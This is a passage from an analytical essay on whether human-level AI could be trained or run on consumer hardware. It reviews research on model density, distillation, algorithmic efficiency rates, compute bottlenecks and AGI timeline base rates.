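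### Fewer parameters for the same score

Puzzles are a narrow test, but general language models also need fewer parameters than they used to. Chaojun Xiao and colleagues measured the trend in *Densing Law of LLMs*, first released in 2024. They define a model's capability density as:

the parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ the parameters the model actually has

A 3-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. The 2025 published version of "Densing Law of LLMs" estimates that the highest density among open models doubles about every 3.5 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of 2^(12/3.5) ≈ 11 each year.

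The trend can't continue indefinitely. Seven years of it would reduce a 70-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 parameters, fewer than LeCun's digit-reading network had. The scores also come from standard tests, which developers of small models have good reason to prepare for.

Some of the savings come from extra training. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

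6 × 8 × 10⁹ parameters × 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP

That is more than twice GPT-3's training compute. Developers are willing to train a small model for longer because it needs less compute each time it is used. A drop in parameter count therefore doesn't show that researchers need less hardware to produce a model of a given ability.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that fit on a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real gap might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise for particular tests.

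This is some of the best evidence for Byrnes's claim about gaming PCs, since it involves general models and hardware that people can buy. If the lag stays the same, a home computer will be able to run a human-level system about a year after a data centre first does. But the lag may not stay the same, because the models that have run on a gaming card so far still fall short of human-level work, and the remaining abilities might be harder to compress.

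### Karpathy's cognitive core

Three years after his experiment with digits, Karpathy proposed removing most of what a language model has memorised and keeping only what it needs for thinking, which he calls the cognitive core. The core would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up. In the interview where he described this, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that about a billion parameters could be enough, far fewer than the largest language models have. His main reason is that most internet text is very poor, so a large part of a big network is used to memorise things that don't help with reasoning.

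Researchers have measured how much information a neural network can store per parameter. In *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained networks on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly how many bits of fact there were to learn. The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained networks on random strings, which have no patterns and can only be predicted by memorising them. They found a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

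At those rates, a billion parameters can hold 2 to 3.6 billion bits, or 250 to 450 megabytes. That is two to four times Landauer's estimate of everything a person remembers, and the meanings of 40,000 words would fill less than 1 percent of that space. Storing 10 gigabytes, Byrnes's original limit, would take 22 to 40 billion parameters. So whether a billion-parameter core could also hold an ordinary person's knowledge depends on whose estimate of that knowledge is right.

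By the same figures, Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, can hold at most about 1.5 × 10¹² bits. It was trained on 1.56 × 10¹³ tokens, so it can store less than a tenth of a bit per token. Even the largest networks therefore discard most of the information in their training data, and keep mainly recurring patterns and facts that many documents repeat.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied to Karpathy that knowledge and intelligence are hard to separate. Some knowledge clearly isn't needed for thinking, such as the contents of a telephone book. But looking things up works only for someone who already knows enough to recognise what is relevant. A doctor who had to look up what a kidney does would hardly know which question to ask next, and a mathematician often solves a problem by noticing that it resembles another one.

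Experience with current systems supports Mowshowitz. Chollet and colleagues write that AI reasons reliably only in subjects that its training data covers well, whereas human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in the same way. They say AGI still needs new ideas, including a way to separate reasoning from knowledge. Karpathy might reply that this limit reflects how developers train models today and doesn't show that separation is impossible. CompressARC reasons about grids with almost no stored facts, so separation is possible for one kind of puzzle. Nobody has built a general system that way, so the figure of a billion parameters remains a guess.

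### How much small models owe to large ones

Many of the best small models learned from bigger ones through distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large model's answers, worked solutions or probabilities for the next word. The chatbot on a floppy disk is an extreme case, because one of the strongest models of 2026 trained it to run on a chip from 1989.

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter model. It trained one copy by trial and error on problems with answers that a program could check, and that copy solved 47 percent of the problems from a difficult American mathematics contest. It trained another copy by distillation, which meant imitating solutions written by the much larger R1, and that copy solved 72.6 percent. DeepSeek concluded that trial and error might need enormous computing power to do as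 well as distillation.

Large models can also improve training text. In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on programming textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5, and on useful code from the internet that GPT-4 had helped select. The model solved about half of a standard set of programming problems, more than many models ten times its size. NVARC also relied heavily on artificially generated puzzles. Karpathy wrote in 2024 that models have to get larger before they can get smaller, because developers need the large ones to turn raw text into better training material.

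A small model doesn't always need to learn from a larger one. The Tiny Recursive Model and CompressARC didn't, but they only solve puzzles. Llama 3 8B is a general model that learned mostly from ordinary text, and Meta made up for its small size by training it with more compute than was used for GPT-3. So far, developers have produced capable general models for home computers by copying from a larger model, training on a large cluster, or, often, both.

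## Does finding efficient methods itself require large computers?

Even if a home computer could run human-level AI, researchers might need a data centre to discover how to build it. AI researchers mostly discover better methods by experiment. They train one network with a change and another without it, then compare the results. If a change helps only large networks, people who can train only small ones will probably miss it.

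### How to measure a better method

Researchers measure progress in algorithmic efficiency by fixing a result and tracking how much computation is needed to reach it. If an old design needs 10²⁰ FLOP of training to reach some score and a new one needs 10¹⁹, efficiency has risen tenfold. Most published rates of improvement for language models are for the compute used to train them, not the compute used to run them.

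In some fields, researchers can rerun old programs to compare them with new ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test for programs that solve logic problems. Programs from 2019 running on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware, so two decades of better methods had helped about as much as two decades of better computers. Progress is uneven across algorithms, though. In a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms, 30 to 43 percent improved faster than hardware on problems with a million items, while many others stagnated.

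Language models are harder to compare, because newer ones usually have more parameters and more training data as well as better methods. Ho and his colleagues separated these effects with a formula for a model's error L in predicting text:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The researchers assumed that better methods have the same effect as multiplying N and D each by a fixed factor every year. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two gains multiply. For example, if better methods double both the effective parameters and the effective data every 16 months, they double the effective compute every 8 months.

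The researchers fitted the formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given error halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of about 3 each year. Growth in computing power over the same period improved the models even more.

### Three, six or sixty times a year

Later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many tests on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. Its main result was a roughly sixfold fall each year.

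*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing result falls. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and their average scores on ten widely used tests. For each score, he tracked the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. The compute fell by a median factor of 16 a year, and by a factor of almost 60 in an average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted most.

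| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Error in predicting text | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined score on many tests | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Average score on ten tests | 16 or 60 times | 2 to 200 |

The first range comes from a later recalculation with updated data. The last is the 80 percent interval of Scher's forecast for the next year, and his best guess was 20 times.

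One reason for the differences is that the lowest estimate leaves out post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason in steps. Another reason is distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Estimates of this kind usually count only the compute used to train the small model, so they show a large gain in efficiency even though the larger model had to be trained first.

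Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave other reasons why Scher's figure might be too high. Developers of newer models are more likely to prepare them for the tests, and the test questions are more likely to have leaked into the training data. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, which isn't included in training compute. Shah first suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, had produced the high rate. Scher repeated the calculation without them and got 44 and 16, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still considered the method unreliable, because the rate ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year depending on the score. But he agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catching up.

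Comparing just two models can give an absurd rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. The Epoch AI post, whose author had worked on some of the other estimates, gives a guess of a factor of 10 per year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

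Other people's guesses and measurements are often nearer the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a factor of about 4 a year, and an estimate of about 3 based on the prices of open models. The catch-up rate is much more useful for predicting how soon an existing ability will reach smaller computers than for judging whether anyone could have produced that ability on a small computer in the first place.

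### Which improvements depended on scale?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated which inventions had made language models more efficient. They started with a small modern transformer and replaced its newer parts with older versions, one at a time:

- the activation function, which determines how an artificial neuron responds to its inputs
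- the positional encoding, which marks the order of the words
- the normalisation, which keeps signals inside the network from becoming too large or small
- the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much the parameters change at each stage of training
- the optimiser, the rule for working out those changes

Most of these inventions saved less than a factor of 2. They also overlapped. Together with the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, they saved a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7. Gundlach and his colleagues then added estimates from other research. These covered mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of the parameters for each token, better training data and better ways of dividing text into tokens:

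7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

The rate Ho and his colleagues found in 2024 implies a roughly 22,000-fold saving between 2012 and 2023, nearly 300 times more.

To find the rest, Gundlach's team trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes. In both cases the error fell toward a floor of about 1.9, the part of the text that no model can predict. With training compute C, the error above that floor was:

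Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's error falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage depends on the size of the experiment. Setting the two errors equal gives:

| Compute for the LSTM, in FLOP | Compute for an equally good transformer | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 times |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26 times |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94 times |
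| 10²² | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 340 times |

A new way to divide compute between parameters and data also mattered more at large scale. In 2020 Kaplan and his colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger networks. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion. Gundlach's team estimated that this change reduced the compute needed at 2023 scale by a further factor of 3.7.

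In total, they could account for a 3,360-fold saving at 2023 scale. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule made up 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total saving was only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware over ten years.

The large figures are much less certain than the small ones. The team trained its models on eight V100 chips over three days, and Epoch AI notes that no LSTM in an earlier version used more than 10¹⁷ FLOP. The estimate for 2023 therefore extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent larger or smaller, the total could range from 485 to 35,860 times, even if the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP stayed the same. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might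 narrow the gap.

Scale-dependent gains also mean that there is no single rate of progress, because the rate depends on which older model is used for comparison. Suppose developers train ever-larger transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these models' advantage over an LSTM grows by 63 percent a year, while their advantage over a plain transformer stays at a factor of 2. The advantage over the LSTM grows only because the developers buy more computers.

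### Better data on small machines

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the effect of training data, which Gundlach's team didn't test themselves. They combined model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained networks with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them mainly on multiple-choice questions. Better text collections reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for better designs. An RTX 5090 could do 10¹⁹ operations in a little over a day at its rated speed, so a person with a gaming PC could use these gains.

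The combined gain was smaller than one would expect from those numbers. Going from the 2019 design and data to those of 2025 saved a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. Much of the benefit came from filtering out poor text, which helps small networks because they have little capacity to waste. Patel and Han think filtering may help large networks less.

Which data counts as better also depends on the test. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge compares Llama 2, which was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with Qwen3, which was trained on vast numbers of artificial mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions. He expects Llama 2 to contain far more information about obscure forum posts from 2008. No one tests for that information, so the change in training data is counted as pure progress.

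### What a small experiment can miss

If the best methods show their advantage only at scale, researchers with small machines could overlook them. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of a method that does worse than its rivals in small experiments but better in large ones. Large computers also make such methods easier to discover. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a scenario in which nobody has yet invented the transformer. With the computers of 2026, even a badly built transformer might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, so somebody would soon notice. In a small experiment, the transformer's advantage would be only sevenfold, and a badly built one could easily lose that advantage and look like a failure.

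If human-level AI needs a learning method like the brain's, and the method needs years of experience before it does anything impressive, a researcher could build it, test it for a day on a gaming card and wrongly reject it. Patel and Han's largest training runs used about 10¹⁹ operations. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's middle estimate, a brain performs that many in less than three hours, and a three-hour-old baby gives little sign that it will one day be able to do mathematics.

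But this problem is less serious if Byrnes is right that one consumer card could train a human-level system from scratch. Such a method would have to work remarkably well with little compute, so a small computer would be a fair place to test it. The measurements by Gundlach's team are still discouraging, because they suggest that a decade of research by thousands of people improved small-scale training of language models by a factor of between 20 and 76, far less than Byrnes needs. However, most of those people were adjusting one type of system, and companies had good reason to prefer ideas that worked in their largest models.

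Forethought also argues that past progress is an unreliable guide to future progress. Using an earlier version of Gundlach's results, it calculates that language models became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025, but would have become only 155 times more efficient if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. This suggests that efficiency would improve slowly if compute stopped growing. But if each new level of compute makes different methods useful, the methods available at the next level might be much better or much worse than past ones.

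### The bitter lesson and the transformer's rivals

Historically, methods able to use more computation kept beating methods built on researchers' own insight. Sutton called this the bitter lesson, and it is an argument for large computers. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the pattern has become more evident since 2010, and more computing power also lets researchers test more ideas.

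The lesson counts against anyone who hopes to write human-level AI by hand, as McCarthy's generation did. It is less of a problem for Byrnes and Chollet, who are both looking for a general learning method. Sutton's examples also come from a period in which computers kept getting faster, which favored methods that could use the extra speed. They don't establish how little computation the winning methods could later need. In chess, one of his examples, a 486 can now probably play at Kasparov's level.

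Some of Byrnes's critics make a similar argument from recent network designs. Alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, process text in quite different ways but perform about as well as transformers. The critics infer that all of these designs face the same bottleneck and that most further gains have to come from scale. If a much more efficient method existed, they would expect at least one of these designs to perform clearly better than the others.

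The usual reply is that the bottleneck may come from the approach these designs share. Developers train all of them to predict the next token of human text by adjusting their parameters in small steps that reduce the error. When systems learn the same task from the same data in the same way, it isn't surprising that they end up with similar abilities. A system that learned by another procedure, or chose its own experiences, might have different limits.

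This reply has a precedent. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a 2016 study compared many variants of the LSTM and found that most brought little benefit. The transformer appeared the following year, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the study that sequence-processing networks had reached a common limit. The precedent shows that a lack of progress within one family of methods is poor evidence about the others. It doesn't prove that another such invention remains to be found, and the transformer needed large computers to show most of its advantage.

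### Do researchers run out of ideas or computers?

Suppose an AI company doubled its research staff but bought no more chips. Whether it would find methods faster depends on how easily researchers can make up for limited experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use σ percent more compute per researcher. When σ is well above 1, researchers and compute can replace each other. When σ is 0, hiring more researchers is useless without more compute, just as hiring more drivers is useless without more lorries.

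Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They got two opposite answers:

| What researchers need | Estimate of σ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of any kind | 2.58 | Researchers can replace compute |
| Experiments close to the size of the largest model | −0.10 | Researchers need more experiments to make progress |

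σ cannot be negative in the paper's model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. The estimates differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so quickly that a nearly full-size experiment became more expensive.

The data can't show which answer is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, because they had only one report of the ratio, for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments a company can run, which is what the second estimate is supposed to measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models what happens when AI systems do AI research, leaves the possible shortage of compute for experiments to future work.

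Even if the second answer is right, it applies only to companies that want to improve their largest models. With 10²⁶ FLOP for research, a company can run one experiment of 10²⁶ FLOP or 100,000 experiments of 10²¹ FLOP each. But a researcher who wants a method for small machines can test it at full size for very little money.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used to train Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, and worked out how much compute the original researchers had reported using for each. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train its 2019 language model, GPT-2, and about half would have been possible on eight H100 chips. A quarter used a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although some of these needed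 many chips for a short time.

The inventors of the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. One RTX 5090 graphics card could do that in five days at its rated speed. Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, which researchers rarely publish. But even if those had used 20 times as much, the card could have done all the work in about three months. So the most important invention in Gundlach's analysis didn't require a large computer, though it became far more valuable on one.

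Other inventions might have been impossible to recognise as useful on small machines, even if researchers had thought of them earlier. For example, Epoch AI suggests that training models to reason in steps would have been a waste of time at GPT-2's size, because it only works well on models that are already fairly capable.

The amount of compute used to develop new methods is also growing. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, Barnett found that the number grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that continued, the typical one in 2028 would use 10²⁴ FLOP. This growth may partly reflect how much compute researchers have, since people with large computers have little reason to use less. Barnett expects that they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier if compute were scarce.

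### Shrinking a training run

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Suppose someone wanted the same abilities for 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what a brain performs in 30 years by Carlsmith's middle estimate. That is a reduction of 500 times, and the time it takes depends on the yearly rate:

years = log(500) ÷ log(yearly rate)

This reduction would not bring the training within reach of a home computer, since an RTX 5090 would need more than 300 years for 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column therefore gives the time until one card could do the training in about a year:

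| Yearly fall in compute | Years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Years to reach 3 × 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times (Patel and Han's small models) | 13.8 | 26.7 |
| 3 times | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| 6 times | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| 60 times | 1.5 | 2.9 |

None of these dates is a safe forecast. The rates come from a period when developers kept building larger models, and some of the gains appear only in large models. The rates may therefore not hold for someone who shrinks a training run.

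Extrapolating the rate of 60-fold a year is especially risky because it covers only about two years, and many of the models that caught up could learn from the larger ones before them. Six years at that rate would reduce Grok 4's training to about 10¹⁶ FLOP, which an RTX 5090 can do in under two minutes. No method could get that much knowledge into a network so quickly, so the rate has to fall at some point. Nobody knows whether that will happen before or after training fits on a home computer.

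The calculation also starts from a model that already exists. Developers who try to reproduce Grok 4's abilities know it can be done, can measure how close they are, and can use the output of large models as training data. Someone looking for the first human-level program on a small computer would have none of those advantages.

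## How long might it take to find the right method?

Turing's estimate of sixty programmers working for fifty years covers only the time to write the program once somebody has worked out what to write. Researchers might first find a human-level program that needs a data centre, and only much later one that runs on a home computer. Byrnes expects a single discovery to lead to both. Most other forecasts concern the first human-level system, on whatever hardware it needs.

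### Guesses from five years to a thousand

Chollet has predicted AGI in 2030. He gives his own laboratory's search for short programs only a 10 to 15 percent chance of success, so his date can't depend mainly on that search. Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought the remaining problems were difficult but solvable, and he based his estimate on intuition from some fifteen years in the field.

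In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that the method he has in mind will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years. He thinks less than five is unlikely, given how far researchers have got, but he rules nothing out. To show how quickly the field can change, he notes that language models went from almost nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was a neglected area as recently as 2012.

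These examples are better evidence of how quickly a method can grow once it exists than of how long it takes to find one. LeCun had a working neural network in 1989, and the transformer appeared in 2017. In both cases researchers already had a method to enlarge, while Byrnes is waiting for one that nobody has yet.

McCarthy is often quoted as saying that human-level AI might take between five and 500 years. Yudkowsky's hundred or thousand years of work is a guess about a much harder task, a program so economical that it comes near the limit of human ingenuity:

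| Forecaster | What somebody has to find | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | AGI | Any | Around 2030 |
| Karpathy | AGI | Any | About 10 years from 2025 |
| McCarthy | Human-level AI | Any | 5 to 500 years |
| Byrnes | A learning method like the brain's | One gaming card | Probably 5 to 25 years from 2025 |
| Yudkowsky | The best program people could manage | Home computer of 1995 | 100 or 1,000 years of work |

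Yudkowsky's number is therefore compatible with Chollet's. Someone could expect AGI in 2030 and still think nobody will fit it on a 1995 PC before the year 3000.

### A base rate for ambitious inventions

In *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the date without relying on anyone's impression of how close the field is. He treated each year of research as one attempt with an unknown chance of success. The longer researchers have gone without succeeding, the lower that chance probably is.

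Let f be the chance someone would have given for success in the very first year. After n years of failure, the estimate for the next year falls to:

1 ÷ (1/f + n)

The chance of at least one success in the next m years is then:

m ÷ (1/f − 1 + n + m)

Davidson counted from 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop took place. To choose f, he looked at how often other ambitious research goals had succeeded, and he settled on about 1 in 300, with a plausible range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. By 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, so the chance of AGI by 2036 was:

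16 ÷ (300 − 1 + 64 + 16) ≈ 4 percent

His overall estimate was about 8 percent, because he also considered versions that count research effort or computing power instead of years. If effort grows by 10 percent a year, for example, researchers do as much work in about seven years as in the field's entire previous history. Counting only years would then greatly understate how many attempts they make per decade.

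By 2026 the number of failed years had risen to 70. Counting only years, the formula gives:

| Chance in the first year | Next 5 years | Next 25 years | Next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.9% | 13% | 37% |
| 1 in 300 | 1.3% | 6.3% | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Searching for one elegant idea is comparable to trying to resolve a mathematical conjecture. AI Impacts collected well-known conjectures, checked how long each had stayed open, and found that about half were resolved within 117 years. That is a chance of about 0.6 percent a year, or 1 in 170, which is inside Davidson's range. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes makes a similar comparison with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. It carries a million-dollar prize, and he has no idea why nobody has proved it. He points out that a proof can be short and elegant and still take a great deal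 of work to find.

Davidson's method deliberately ignores what AI systems can already do. That makes it a poor way to forecast the first human-level system, because progress since 1956, such as programs that write software and prove theorems, is evidence about when that system will arrive. The method is more useful for forecasting a human-level program that runs on a home computer, because we have less evidence about that. But such a program would also be human-level AI, so its chance of appearing by any date can't be higher than the chance for human-level AI in general.

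### Counting the missing ideas

Another approach is to count the important insights of the past, guess how many more the field needs, and assume that they keep arriving at the same rate. If insights arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, then k of them take k/λ years on average, with a typical deviation of √k/λ. At one insight every four years, for instance:

| Insights still missing | Average wait | Typical deviation |
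|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 5 | 20 years | 9 years |
| 20 | 80 years | 18 years |

So someone who believes a single idea is missing should be very unsure about the date, even if the expected wait is short. The idea could come next month or take three times as long as expected.

The past rate of invention is hard to use as a guide because it depends on which inventions we count. Gundlach and his colleagues attributed most of the efficiency that language models gained between 2012 and 2023 to just two inventions, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule. At that rate, twenty more inventions of similar importance would take over a century. Barnett found 36 innovations in two recent models. Most were modest, and twenty more of that size might take only a few years. We also can't count insights that nobody has had, so estimates of how many remain mostly reflect how hard people think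 the problem is.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* questioned Byrnes's belief in a simple core of intelligence by suggesting that there might instead be 20 separate innovations in how the brain learns, a number the commenter admitted to making up. The genome has room for that many. Evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful when it appears, so the commenter expects that each innovation would also be useful to an engineer. Researchers would then find them one at a time, improving their systems along the way.

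Another commenter replied that this depends on the order in which people find the parts. Inventors developed the steam engine in steps, and every version worked. But someone who takes a modern steam engine apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Researchers who copy the brain are in the same position as the person copying the engine. If this is right, slow progress so far is weaker evidence of a long wait than it seems, because the copy could look useless until shortly before it worked.

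### Cheaper experiments

A reply to Byrnes gives a reason to expect the discovery soon even if language models stop improving. The commenter estimated in 2025 that a training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, perhaps roughly the computation of a human lifetime, cost about $200,000, and expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. If human-level AI becomes possible around the time when people can afford many experiments of that size, it should become possible about now.

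A lifetime's computation depends on how many operations the brain performs, so the price does too. At the commenter's rates, thirty years of learning would cost:

| Brain's computation | FLOP in 30 years | Cost in 2025 | Expected cost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (Byrnes's upper bound) | 10²³ | $67,000 | $10,000 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (Carlsmith's middle estimate) | 10²⁴ | $670,000 | $100,000 |
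| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (top of Carlsmith's main range) | 10²⁶ | $67 million | $10 million |

In the first row, a university group could pay for several attempts a year. In the last row, only a well-funded company could pay for even one.

A second commenter asked why the relevant amount of computation should be one lifetime's and not something closer to evolution's, which Cotra estimated at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The first commenter agreed that both deserve some weight, but gave evolution less because it seems an "insanely inefficient" search method.

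To estimate how much this disagreement matters, suppose the required amount of computation is equally likely to lie at any order of magnitude between 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹, a span of 17 orders of magnitude. If the price keeps falling at the commenter's rate, a fixed budget will buy about 44 times as much computation after ten years. That is 1.6 more orders of magnitude, or a tenth of the span. If the budget also grows tenfold, it covers about 16 percent. The commenter put the chance of AGI within a decade at around 20 percent if progress on language models fizzled out, which is slightly higher but not unreasonable for someone who gives extra weight to the low end.

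A weakness of the argument is that runs of this size aren't new. OpenAI used 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020. The largest laboratories have been able to afford lifetime-sized experiments for six years, and none of them has announced a method that learns as a person does. The fall in price mostly lets more people try. That could matter a great deal if the discovery needs an unusual idea that large laboratories would not pursue, but much less if nobody is close to having the necessary idea.

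The argument is also in tension with Byrnes's own estimate that training a human-level system will take a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP. That much compute costs about $13,000 at the 2025 price, and many research groups could have afforded it years ago. If the estimate is right, the price of computing stopped being the main obstacle some time ago, and further price cuts shouldn't bring the discovery much closer.

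### Decades of searching in the brain

The second commenter also pointed out that neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found the brain's core algorithm for intelligence, "if that's even a thing". If language models showed some intelligence and then stalled, that wouldn't prove that one simple insight would supply the rest.

Byrnes concedes most of the facts. According to *Foom & Doom 1*, there are dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and the simulations that come with some of them have no practical use. A correct and complete theory would let somebody build a program that can see, talk and invent new sciences, so evidently no one has such a theory, despite decades of work and billions of dollars.

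Byrnes replies with cases in which people overlooked a simple idea for a long time. Travellers carried suitcases for years before anyone put wheels on them. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. Byrnes admits that such cases are rare for technologies with enormous profits at stake. He also draws his examples only from successes, and it would be much harder to list the simple ideas that people looked for in vain because they didn't exist.

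The cortex is better evidence than the suitcase because we know that it works. It proves that a method exists, but not that people can find it quickly. Jonas and Kording's experiment with a 1970s processor suggests that the usual tools of neuroscience might not be enough. Byrnes expects the detailed findings to become useful once someone understands the outline. Engineers could then consult some 100,000 papers on the brain whenever they got stuck. That would shorten the work after the discovery, but not the search for it.

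By early 2026 language models had improved a great deal, but Byrnes hadn't changed his mind about them. In an interview with Liron Shapira for the podcast *Doom Debates*, he said he had stopped predicting that they would "plateau", because a system can keep improving at some things, as chess engines do at chess, and never manage others. He accepted that coding agents were impressive, though he hadn't installed one himself, and said their power would probably have surprised him if he'd had to guess it beforehand.

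Between 30,000 BC and today, people developed science, technology and a world economy without any outside teacher. Byrnes doubts that millions of language models would do the same if they were sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years with no new training data. They can work out a new concept within a conversation, but their parameters stay fixed, so they can't absorb it and keep building on it for months or years. He thinks that kind of learning requires a different kind of system, one that keeps changing its parameters as it learns.

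Liron suggested a patch in which a second program would watch the model, take notes and start a new training run every few days. Byrnes answered that companies had put an enormous effort into coding in particular, so people shouldn't draw general conclusions from how good the models had become at it. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that the patch would fail. Nobody had tested it for even a year. If it does work, large companies may soon reach human-level AI through engineering, on large computers, without finding the method that needs less computing power.

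### From the first system to an economical one

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in the replies to *Foom & Doom 1* that researchers will have a weak version of any new method before they have the complete one. The weak version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime to match the best experts, so it would appear first on a very large cluster. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will have used a much bigger machine to automate large parts of AI research.

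The thousandfold gap would then close gradually. If efficiency improves at the rate that Ho and his colleagues found for language models, a factor of 3 a year, it takes:

log(1,000) ÷ log(3) ≈ 6.3 years

If efficiency improves by a factor of 10 a year, a thousandfold improvement takes three years. This rate, like the earlier one, comes from language models. A new method might improve faster because researchers would find the easy savings first.

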